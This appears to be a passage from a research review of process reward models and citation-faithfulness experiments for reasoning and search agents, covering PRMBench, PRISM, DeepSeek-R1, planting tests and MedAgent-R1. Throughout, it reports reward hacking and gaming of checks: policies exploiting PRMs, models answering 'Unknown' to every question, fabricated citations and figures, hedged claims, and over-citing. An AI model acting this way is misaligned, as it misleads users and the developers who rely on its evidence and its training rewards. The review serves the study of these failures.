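*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training labels. In PRM800K, the human-labelled set from Lightman's team, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the whole solutions are, because a flawed solution often contains many sound steps before the mistake. A PRM that learns to label each step separately can therefore do well by favouring "correct". On PRMBench, a test of step scoring, the Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps and 69.3% of the incorrect ones. GenPRM, which writes out its reasoning before it scores a step, does not lean this way. It accepted only 26% of the incorrect steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

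The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects whole answers, and the developer picks one of the accepted answers at random. Let p be the proportion of the policy's answers that are right and a the proportion of wrong answers that the scorer accepts. If it accepts every right answer, then with many answers to choose from:

chance that the selected answer is right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)

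If 30% of a policy's answers are right and the scorer accepts 60% of the wrong ones, at most about 42% of accepted answers will be right, however many answers the policy writes. Wrongly rejecting right answers sets no such ceiling, because with enough attempts a right one will be accepted. The calculation assumes a yes-or-no scorer, and a PRM with graded scores can do better if its highest scores are also its most reliable.

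The paper's remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM to score a correct step higher than an incorrect one that follows the same earlier lines. Many of the incorrect steps are later steps from the same solution, moved earlier. For example, the roots of a quadratic equation might appear before the algebra that produces them. Such a step is true but doesn't follow from the lines before it. This training makes the PRM's scores depend more on whether a step follows from its evidence, though the PRM still scores steps only by reading them.

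Training with PRISM cut the share of incorrect steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps that it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with the new PRM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, against 31.2% with the original PRM, but it scored slightly lower on two other benchmarks, including OlympiadBench (4.0% against 5.0%).

### The case for leaving steps unrewarded

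DeepSeek-AI's reasons for leaving PRMs out of DeepSeek-R1 fit these results. The company said that reasoning steps are hard to define and judge, and that PRMs lead to reward hacking. Once a policy learns to exploit a PRM, the developer has to retrain the PRM, which takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek-AI did find PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but it judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too limited for the computation they added.

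*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) offers a different kind of evidence against step rewards. The study uses two tasks in which a model must draw a conclusion from stated facts or recognise that it can't. In one, the facts are equations about restaurant prices, and half of the questions lack a needed equation, so the right answer to those is "Unknown". Training with GRPO and outcome rewards led all three models tested to answer "Unknown" every time, which is right for half of the questions and requires no use of the facts.

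The researchers tried many step rewards on these tasks. They split the reasoning by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They scored steps with a language model as judge, with a rule that matched intermediate values, and with a measure of the model's uncertainty. They also varied how the step and outcome rewards combined. None of these variations gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either task. Putting a correct worked solution into every GRPO group did work, and the best model then answered 99.3% of the price questions correctly.

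The matching rule's failure is the most interesting result, because the policy had no learned PRM to fool. But the paper gives no figures for these attempts, and the models had only 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. A model that can't complete any chain of equations may need to see a correct solution before a reward for steps can help. The study also shows that a dataset pairing answerable questions with unanswerable ones can do part of a causal check's work without a separate test. Restoring the missing equation would leave the "Unknown" model's answer unchanged, but its zero accuracy on the answerable questions already shows that it ignores the evidence.

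Other results are evidence against abandoning step-level rewards. *PRIME* (2026) combined a reward for correct answers with a judgement of whether the reasoning was sound. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the PRM but corrects for its tendency to score fluent but wrong solutions too highly. It reports consistent gains on several mathematics tests and concludes that step scores work best for comparing attempts, within limits set by the final answer.

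Rahman and colleagues trained without known answers. After they added format rules, a policy rewarded by their best PRM averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, against 43.9% for one rewarded for matching the known answers. This reward used only the PRM's final verdict and gave every part of an attempt the same credit. A version that credited individual steps scored 44.0% on three of the tests, against 41.1% for uniform credit, but it too led to padding unless the reward penalized the number of steps.

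Together these results support a narrower conclusion than DeepSeek-AI's. Training on a PRM's raw score alone is dangerous, but step judgements can help when the final answer or strict format rules limit what the policy can gain from them. The same caution applies to rewarding a policy for citing or using evidence, because it can learn to raise that score too.

### Steps that a tool or a rule can check

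Another response to the audits is to have something other than a language model judge the steps. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service, to help label steps for training a PRM. A language model turns each step into a query. For example, if a step gives x = 14 as the solution to 60x − 30(20 − x) = 660, Wolfram Alpha solves the equation and the system compares the results. The final label also depends on whether solutions that continue from the step reach the right answer.

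The PRM in *GroundedPRM*, trained on 40,000 labelled samples, scored 39.7 on ProcessBench, against 31.5 for the Math-Shepherd PRM, which had 445,000. A PRM trained on the same number of human-labelled samples as *GroundedPRM* scored 39.0. The *GroundedPRM* labels are efficient, but the strongest PRM in *ScalePRM*, a larger model trained on the majority votes of a language-model judge, detected mistakes better, scoring 67.5. Labels from Wolfram Alpha alone gave only 35.0. The *GroundedPRM* team explains that such tools catch arithmetic errors but often miss deeper flaws in the logic, since a correct calculation can still be the wrong one to do. The PRM is still a language model that predicts these labels, and *GroundedPRM* leaves its use in reinforcement learning to future work, so it is unclear whether it would be harder for a policy to fool.

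*Beyond Outcome Verification* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with fixed rules that check each step during training, a method it calls Verifiable Process Reward Models. Pronesti, Belz and Hou applied it to judging the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines set out the criteria and how one decision leads to the next. F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was up to 20% higher than for leading models and 6.5% higher than with a reward for the final label alone. They also report that the reasoning was better grounded in the evidence and that its steps agreed more often with the final label.

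Of these studies, this one is closest to the work of a research assistant that reads documents. It shows that rules can work outside mathematics, though in a field that has already written its rules down. A program can confirm that a "high risk" rating follows from the answer that the trial did not assign patients at random, but confirming that answer requires reading the trial report.

Checking reasoning steps requires the least judgement in formal proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* used the proof checker Lean to reward individual proof steps, and these rewards worked better than outcome-only rewards in most settings.

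### What an evidence check would add to a checked step

When Lean accepts a proof, each step follows from the stated assumptions, so a separate check that they support each step would add nothing. Dependence can be tested unusually cleanly by deleting an assumption and rerunning the checker to see whether the proof still holds, with no probabilities to compare and no control run. But this test doesn't show how the policy produced the proof, which it may have memorised whole. That seems unlikely to matter to anyone using the theorem, since the proof is valid either way. Rewarding a policy for depending on the assumptions it is given could even penalise it for knowing a result.

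Ordinary program testing already includes a causal check. A program that always prints 14 may pass one test, but it will fail when the input changes. Developers vary the inputs because they want the output to depend on them, and each extra test takes little more than another run.

Wolfram Alpha can't check the step from words to formulas. It can confirm that x = 14 follows from an equation containing 660, but not that 660 is the number in the user's question. A policy that recognises a familiar problem might write down the familiar numbers after someone has changed one of them. Comparing the equation with the question would catch this without rerunning the policy. The PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested did best on this kind of mismatch, with average falls of 0.85 and 0.45 when the numbers in the question changed. Intervening would also give an estimate of how often the policy relies on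 the familiar version, including when the familiar numbers happen to be right.

When a step combines a calculation with a retrieved fact, checking the calculation is not enough. Suppose the assistant writes, "The library opened in 1911, so it was 50 years old in 1961 [2]." A program can check the subtraction, but 1911 needs the same checks as any other cited date. If the date on the cited page changed and the assistant kept 1911, the subtraction would still be correct.

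## Experiments on whether models use the sources they cite

Researchers have run causal tests of whether models use the sources they cite, including some models trained with rewards for right answers. If that training already made citations faithful, step rewards would not need a separate check that the reasoning depends on the cited evidence.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues devised a test with four steps:

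1. The model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites a passage for each statement.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. The tester finds the statement in the new answer and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

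The passage that the model originally cited usually stays in the context, and the planted words are a fragment, such as "Emperor penguin", that states no fact on its own. A switch in citation therefore suggests that the model was matching words rather than choosing citations by what the passages state.

The team ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five passages for each. When the team added the words to a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited, the model cited that passage 57% of the time, which is the source of the paper's "up to 57%". The rate was 55% for passages that the model had cited for something else and 12% for random passages.

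These rates count only the 63–70% of new answers in which the original statement reappeared. The team did not run the test without the planted words, so the rates also include any citations the altered passage would have received anyway.

### Subtracting what happens without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with that comparison added. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model and required exactly one citation per sentence. They planted the four consecutive words in each cited sentence that had the most characters.

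In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 summarised an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though the Ledger article was still available.

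To find how much of the effect the planted words caused, the researchers calculate:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

The second term is zero when the words are planted in an uncited passage. Removing them restores the original prompt, so a model that always picks its most likely next token repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. Random passages need a control run because the test also swaps in a passage from another question, so removing the words does not restore the original prompt. With nothing planted, the models cited these swapped-in passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

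The control matters most for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. If citations anywhere in the new answer count, the base model's rate of citing the altered passage is 79% to 90%, depending on the dataset. This high raw rate came from how the tester selected the passages, so it isn't evidence of post-rationalisation. The tester chose passages that the answer already cited, which makes the control rate 100%. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the words planted and in all 69 without them, an attributable rate of −16 percentage points.

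Counting only citations attached to the matching sentence gives positive attributable rates of 10.6 to 19.7 points, so the artefact had hidden a smaller real effect. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation on the same statement, so their 55% does not have this flaw.

In the main version of the test, which put the words in an uncited passage, the attributable rate on Natural Questions was 14.0%, far below the 57% for Command R+. Different counting rules explain only part of the gap. In Khan and Bhuyan's control runs, the four words reappeared in 60–74% of answers. Even if only 60% of answers were counted and they included every switched citation, the rate would rise from 14.0% to only about 23%. Differences in the model, the prompt and the choice of words must account for much of the rest.

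Tests that replace or delete a page need controls too. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an audit of how a document's presentation affects citations in AI search, turning prose into a bulleted list without changing any words had an estimated effect of 6.7 percentage points. A tester who replaces a page with a differently formatted one could therefore mistake the effect of the formatting for a response to the new page's content. Deleting page 2 can also cause page 3 to be renumbered as page 2, so *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps every document's label fixed during removal tests.

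*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer that passed a citation audit even though one cited document had little influence and seven uncited documents changed the output. Faizan and Alharthi removed each of ten documents in turn and usually counted a document as influential if its effect was at least the median. This threshold labels about half the documents influential, however small their effects are. Since the model could cite at most two documents, the threshold makes it very likely that some uncited ones will be counted as influential.

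### Training for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other teams had trained from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers. The table shows attributable rates in per cent when the words were planted in an uncited passage.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
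| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three sets use Wikipedia passages and RAGTruth uses other web text. None of the agents improved on the base model by more than chance could explain. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8).

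R-Search is also the only one of the three agents trained with rewards for search steps as well as the answer. A single agent is not enough to show that the step rewards caused the difference, but they clearly did not make its citations more faithful. None of the agents' rewards depended on which passage a sentence cited, so citing the wrong one was not penalized.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, which would halve the base model's rate on Natural Questions. It could have missed a smaller improvement there, such as training removing a quarter of the switched citations. The RAGTruth results are more precise, and their 95% intervals exclude any improvement larger than 0.7 points.

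The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages so that differences in retrieval wouldn't affect the comparison. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit when agents choose their own searches. It also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the study had no model trained on the same data by other means.

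### What a switched citation means

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a competing explanation for the switches. The prompt restricted the model to answering from the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage contains the words of the model's answer. The model may have been following the prompt when it cited that passage. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

It fits some cases better than others. The fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" leaves out Ledger's role, which the article in passage 1 includes. But four words can also contain a whole fact. If a tester added "library opened in 1911" to a page about Tarn Street, citing that page would be reasonable. Checking whether each altered passage supports the claim would separate these cases.

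The test can also miss post-rationalised citations. If a model answers from memory but picks its supporting passage by meaning, planted fragments won't change its citation. The attributable rate is therefore not an estimate of how many citations are post-rationalised, and the true share could be higher or lower.

This limits Khan and Bhuyan's proposal to use the test as a reward. During training, a program would plant words from the policy's own answer in an uncited passage, run the policy again and penalise it if its citation moved to that passage. The check needs no language-model judge, and it would discourage citing by word matching. But a policy could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore out-of-place text fragments while still answering from memory.

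### Inside one model's decision to cite

Planting words can change a citation without changing the answer, which suggests that a model may choose the two separately. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the mechanism behind citation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

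They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other and measures what changes. Here they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. Each patch received a score:

score = (preference after patching − preference with irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

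The researchers copy values from the relevant run into the irrelevant one. A score of 1 means this patch fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect.

In one example, the document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for Uganda's capital. The model's internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question differ between the two runs because only the relevant document mentions Uganda. Copying those values between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", had less influence. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between document and question, and that it may cite in parallel with working out the answer.

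Many parts of the network contributed to the model's preference for citing. Disrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between words, removed more than 60% of that preference, but no single head could restore most of it. Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations on simple questions and barely changed the answers. A reward for citations could likewise improve the policy's citing habits while its answers still came from memory.

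The experiment doesn't show that the model would cite any document that mentions Uganda. The irrelevant documents were randomly chosen sentences, presumably about other subjects, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones just by matching names. A sentence about Uganda's coffee exports would have been a stricter comparison. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced its answers, and they studied only one model, mostly with a single short document.

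### Deleting documents during a search

A research agent uses documents both to write its answer and to decide what to search for next. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked for the political party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. The agent first found a passage that named Linda Lingle as the governor but did not mention her party. It then searched for Lingle and found the party. The first passage was not enough to answer the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

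To measure this kind of usefulness, the researchers took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where most questions need facts from two articles. The agent, built on the same Qwen model that Khan and Bhuyan used, could search up to four times and read ten paragraphs after each search. The researchers deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, and replayed the search from that point. Their score for causal usefulness combined how much worse the final answer became, how much less relevant material the next query found, and how many extra turns the agent needed.

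They compared this score with each document's apparent usefulness, meaning how much it improved the answer of a model that received only the question and that document. Across 23,322 deletions, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means that neither ranking predicts the other.

This result is weaker than it looks because the measure of apparent usefulness barely varied. Only 3.3% of documents improved the lone reader's answers, which were poor with or without them. The researchers stress that 35.7% of documents were causally useful but apparently useless, though they also note that this share adds little to the correlation. An overlap of 35.6% would be expected by chance, since 96.7% of documents had no apparent use and 36.85% had a positive causal effect.

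The researchers also replaced the reader with scores from two standard methods of ranking search results. The correlation was still close to zero (−0.016), although this check covered only the 41% of cases in which the two methods agreed.

The causal score may overstate how many documents were causally useful. Deleting a document slightly improved the final answer on average, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effects of individual deletions varied widely. Some deletions may have changed the outcome by changing the course of the search rather than by removing needed information. The study had no control run, such as deleting a paragraph known to be irrelevant, to show how often this happens.

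Even so, the Lingle example shows a risk of rewarding relevance. If a PRM scores a search turn by whether the retrieved documents answer the user's question, the turn that found Lingle's name gets no credit. The policy could learn to skip such turns and search for pages that resemble the question.

A support check on each step avoids this mistake. If the agent writes "The sixth governor was Linda Lingle" and cites the first passage, the passage supports that step even though it doesn't include a party. A support check can therefore credit useful intermediate steps without deleting documents and replaying the search, but it can't show whether the name changed the next query.

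The researchers found some evidence that agents use names from relevant documents in their next query. Names that occurred more in relevant than in irrelevant documents appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. A developer could look for such names without replaying the search, but the model may have remembered a name instead of taking it from a document.

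### Asking for citations without supplying sources

A model with no documents to read can cite works that don't exist. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined whether post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes this more common. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting answers.

The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal law, scientific literature and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve models from three families answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. Each family included a base model, a version trained on example answers, a version trained on preferences between answers, and the final release.

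On the questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for final releases. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share rose from 34.2% to 73.7% for post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% for base models, a difference of 47.8 points between the two changes.

A longer answer has more room for citations, so another prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. With this prompt, post-trained models fabricated citations in about 45% of answers. Asking for citations therefore raised the rate by about 28 percentage points beyond the effect of length. This gap was 12.6 points under the originally registered scoring procedure, which Naboulsi corrected after finding that it accepted too many citations as real.

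The fall among base models is less informative, because they rarely cited anything. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, but it fabricated more often when asked for citations. Across all fifteen models, the difference between the two groups was still 41.5 points.

These results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but they don't establish it. Most of the rise in fabrication had already happened by the end of training on example answers, which uses no reward. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most on the obscure works, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so they supply references when asked, whether or not they can produce real ones.

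Naboulsi also tested whether a reward based only on surface features of the citations would favour these models. A scorer that saw only those features rated the final release above its base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. The scorer mainly rewarded the number of citations, so using it as a reward would encourage a policy to add citations whether or not the cited works exist.

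The exact rates are uncertain because a language model judged which citations were real. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the full scoring procedure caught 78% of the fabricated citations, and no second person checked the labels. The study also can't show how often a model ignores a source it has read. But it may explain why Khan and Bhuyan found so little change. Their base model had already been through instruction training, and in Naboulsi's experiment most of the increase in fabrication came at that stage.

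### Audits of deployed search products

Audits of AI search products mostly measure whether citations are accurate. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that these tools invented links and cited copied versions of articles, and Fortune (2025) reported an overall error rate above 60%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–80% across search and research products. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in the researchers' own search agent. Over 94% of links from the major developers' models worked, but the cited pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. An outside auditor can measure support because the answer and the cited page are both visible. To measure whether the answer depends on a cited passage, the auditor would also need to know which passages the model received,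 change one while keeping the others fixed, and run the model again, which these products don't normally allow. An auditor could edit a page on their own website and repeat the question, but the product might retrieve different pages or use a stored copy, so comparing the two answers would not isolate the effect of the edit.

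## Training experiments that reward citations for supporting the claim

Outside auditors compare claims with the pages they cite. During training, a developer can do the same for every answer the policy writes and base the reward on the result. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained an agent this way to answer medical exam questions. They also tested whether the agent's answers depended on what it had read, something the reward did not measure.

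Chen and colleagues' agent uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and can search clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of medical papers. After searching, it writes a short evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a numbered search result, and then gives its answer. They first trained it on 38,000 worked examples from stronger models, keeping only those with correct answers and reasonably well-supported claims. They then trained it using GRPO with eight attempts per question.

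### Withholding credit for a right answer

During reinforcement learning, an entailment model reads each claim alongside each search result that the claim cites and estimates the probability that the result supports it. The claim's score is the highest of these estimates, or 0 if it cites nothing. If every claim scores above 0.7, the attempt's support score is the average over its claims. If even one claim falls short, the support score is −0.5. The full reward is:

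reward = (right answer × gate) + 0.5 × support score + 0.2 × search relevance − 0.1 × search cost

"Right answer" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The gate is 1 if the support score is positive and 0 otherwise. Search relevance is the share of searches that returned something relevant to the query. Search cost rises from 0 with no searches to 1 with eight or more.

Suppose the agent makes three searches, all relevant, which together add 0.2 − 0.1 × 3/8 = 0.16. It writes three claims that score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, so its support score is 0.90, and its answer is right. The reward is 1 + 0.45 + 0.16 = 1.61. If the agent instead takes the third claim from memory, and the result it cites gets an entailment score of 0.40, the support score becomes −0.5, the gate closes, and the reward falls to 0 − 0.25 + 0.16 = −0.09.

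| Attempt | Reward with the gate | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, every claim supported | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Right answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Wrong answer, every claim supported | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Wrong answer, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The gate makes a right answer with one unsupported claim earn less than a wrong answer with good citations, whereas without the gate it would earn more. The gated agent was still slightly more accurate than the one that Chen and colleagues trained for right answers alone.

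| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, outcome reward only | 74.6 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, support score but no gate | 75.0 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, support score and gate | 75.1 | 4.7 |

The fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or cite results that don't support them. GPT-5.5 judged this on 800 questions. Because the judge was not the entailment model used in training, the agent could not have achieved its low rate just by exploiting that model's quirks.

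Training with the outcome reward alone made the agent more accurate but nearly doubled its fabrication rate. In one example, the agent correctly recommended adding empagliflozin for a patient with diabetes and heart disease, but wrote that the drug had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events; 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent had not retrieved the trial and did not cite a source for the claim.

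The "fabrication" label also covers true claims that lack a citation. Depending on the model, 72% to 98% of claims had a citation, so missing citations could account for anything from a small part to nearly all of the 31.8%. They aren't the whole explanation, because two physicians who reviewed only cited claims also found many more unsupported ones from the outcome-only agent. However, their sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had marked as fabricated, so it can't be used to estimate how common unsupported cited claims were.

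The support score accounts for more of the improvement than the gate does. When Chen and colleagues removed both, the fabrication rate was 28.5%. Adding the support score cut it to 12.8%, and then adding the gate cut it to 4.7%. The full reward also reduced fabrication in a 14-billion-parameter agent, whose rate was 15.2% before reinforcement learning, 30.5% with the outcome reward and 4.3% with the full reward.

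The support score is an average, so an agent could score well by writing a single safe claim and omitting the rest. To check for missing evidence, Chen and colleagues compared each summary with the claims that three physicians thought it should contain. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 65.1 before reinforcement learning to 82.6 with the full reward, but fell to 58.7 with the outcome reward. The gated agent therefore covered more of the relevant evidence and also cited it better.

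### Replacing the evidence

After training, Chen and colleagues replaced all the agent's search results with results for unrelated questions. In another run, they replaced the agent's results with a notice that the search had found nothing relevant. The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

| Training | Agent's own results | Unrelated results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
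| Outcome reward only | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Support score and gate | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

Unrelated search results lowered the gated agent's accuracy by 16.6 points and the outcome-only agent's by 5.2. These drops may be slightly off because they may compare different questions. Chen and colleagues describe a test on 800 questions, but the accuracies in the first column are averages for the full exam sets. The accuracies with unrelated results are directly comparable, and they also show that the gated agent, at 58.5%, relied more on its search results than the outcome-only agent, at 69.4%.

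Although the reward checked only support, dependence probably rose because reading the results was the easiest way to earn the reward. An agent that takes a figure from a search result passes almost every time, while one that writes it from memory passes only if a result happens to contain the same figure. The agent also writes its evidence summary before its answer, so the claims it has taken from the results can shape the answer. If this explanation is right, a support check would raise dependence less for subjects where the model's memory usually agrees with the sources, because claims from memory would pass too.

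Part of the gap arose because the outcome-only agent became much better at answering these exams from memory. Without search results, its accuracy was about ten points higher than before reinforcement learning. The gated agent's accuracy was about three points lower than before, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that the gated agent did not learn to feign ignorance, which a support reward gives it no reason to do.

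However, the gated agent is less useful when a search fails. Whether this is a fault depends on whether it refuses to answer or answers wrongly. Its instructions are to say when the evidence is insufficient. Refusing to choose an answer counts as a mistake in these figures, just like copying a wrong answer from an irrelevant page, though a hospital would much prefer the refusal.

The test also works on the whole set of results at once and checks only the final answer, so it doesn't show whether each claim depended on the result it cited. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce only grounding, their term for citation support, and not what they call causal faithfulness.

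Their own example of good behaviour illustrates the difference. Given the same diabetes patient, the gated agent first retrieved a guideline recommending a drug from either of two classes, without naming one. The agent then searched for trials of empagliflozin. Neither the question as printed nor the guideline excerpt mentions empagliflozin, so the name apparently came from memory. The agent found the trial, cited it correctly and passed the gate. A doctor might work the same way, and the citation is useful. But the agent seems to have chosen the drug before reading the evidence for it, and the support check gave it full credit.

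### Why the planting test found no change

Khan and Bhuyan found no clear change in how models cited after training for right answers, whereas Chen and colleagues found that citing got much worse. The results probably differ mainly because the studies measured different failures. Khan and Bhuyan required one citation per sentence, planted words in uncited passages, and checked whether those words changed the citation. A model that leaves out a citation or invents a figure can do well on this test, but Chen and colleagues count both as fabrication.

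The agents were also trained differently. Search-R1, one of the agents Khan and Bhuyan tested, writes thoughts, search queries and a final answer, according to *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025). Rewarding right answers in that format gives the agent little practice at citing, well or badly. Chen's agent wrote a cited summary in every training attempt, and the outcome reward reinforced whatever summary came with a right answer. Chen's agent also chose its own searches and could stop before finding support, while Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages.

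Chen and colleagues also tested Search-R1, which helps to separate these explanations. Its fabrication rate was 25.2%, compared with 17.7% for the ordinary Qwen model with retrieved passages. An agent can therefore look no worse than its base model on the planting test but worse on a support test. However, Search-R1 had trained on general questions, and Chen and colleagues note that the unfamiliar medical material may have contributed to its higher rate. Running the planting test on their own three agents would give a cleaner comparison.

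### Ways to pass without better evidence

Chen and colleagues looked for three ways in which their agent might have gamed the support score.

- An agent could decide on its answer and then search for text that repeats it. To look for this, the researchers measured how similar the search queries were to the answers. The similarity was 0.41 for the gated agent and 0.38 before reinforcement learning, so training had barely changed it. But the starting agent may already have searched this way, and the empagliflozin query shows that the gated agent sometimes did.
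- An agent could write claims so vague that almost any page supports them. The gated agent used 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence, compared with 2.1 for the outcome-only agent. Counting terms can miss hedging, though. "Empagliflozin may help some patients with diabetes" contains two specific terms and is still hard to contradict. When the researchers doubled the weight on the support score, they did see hedging, and accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.1%.
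- An agent could copy sentences from its sources. Word overlap between claims and the best-supporting evidence was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, up slightly from 0.31. In 50 attempts that the researchers read, 78% combined several passages. A low overlap doesn't rule out selective use of a source. An agent could report a drug's benefit in its own words and leave out the warning in the next sentence, and the claim would pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their entailment model may miss omitted caveats.

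In a sample of 200 claims, the entailment model flagged 84.2% of the unsupported ones and missed about one in six. A policy could also learn which kinds of unsupported claims it misses and write more of them. The separate GPT-5.5 judge would detect this unless it missed the same claims. One in eight of the claims that the entailment model flagged was actually supported, and a single false alarm removes all the agent's credit for a right answer.

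The reward also does little to stop the agent from citing too much. A claim gets the highest score among its citations, so an extra citation can raise the score but never lower it. Chen and colleagues intended the search penalty to discourage this, but it applies to searches rather than citations. An agent that has made three searches can cite all three results after every claim without further penalty. Removing the search penalty raised the fabrication rate only from 4.7% to 5.8%, which suggests that the penalty did little to prevent fabrication.

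### Crediting citations only when the answer is right

In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) limit over-citing directly by reading no more than 20 cited pages per answer. Their agents search the web to answer questions that combine several clues. For example, an agent might have to name the architect who designed the library on Tarn Street and was born in the same town as a certain novelist. The agent could find the architect from the first clue, ignore the birthplace, and still earn the full outcome reward.

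To reward more thorough work, the researchers have a language model break each question into single facts before training. After each attempt, a judge model checks three things about each fact:

1. The final response names the people, places or things that the fact involves.
2. The cited pages support the fact.
3. Other supported facts connect it to the answer.

The citation score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. The researchers divide it by the highest share in the group of attempts, and combine it with the outcome reward:

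reward = 0.7 × right answer + 0.3 × right answer × (citation score ÷ best citation score in the group)

A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. A right answer earns 0.7 with no supported facts and 1 with the best citations in the group. This rule is softer than the gate in *MedAgent-R1*, which takes away all credit for the right answer. It can still strongly affect training, because when every attempt in a GRPO group is right, which attempts the update favours depends only on their citations.

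With this reward, a 4-billion-parameter agent answered 17.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a hard web-search test, compared with 14.7% with the outcome reward. Across four tests at the longest context length, the average gain was 8.0 points for this agent and 6.0 for one with 30 billion parameters. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents finished within a length limit, there were about ten facts to support per question. Before reinforcement learning, 4.5 of these passed every check, compared with 4.0 after outcome training and 5.2 after training with the citation score. Outcome training again made the evidence worse, but by much less than in the medical study.

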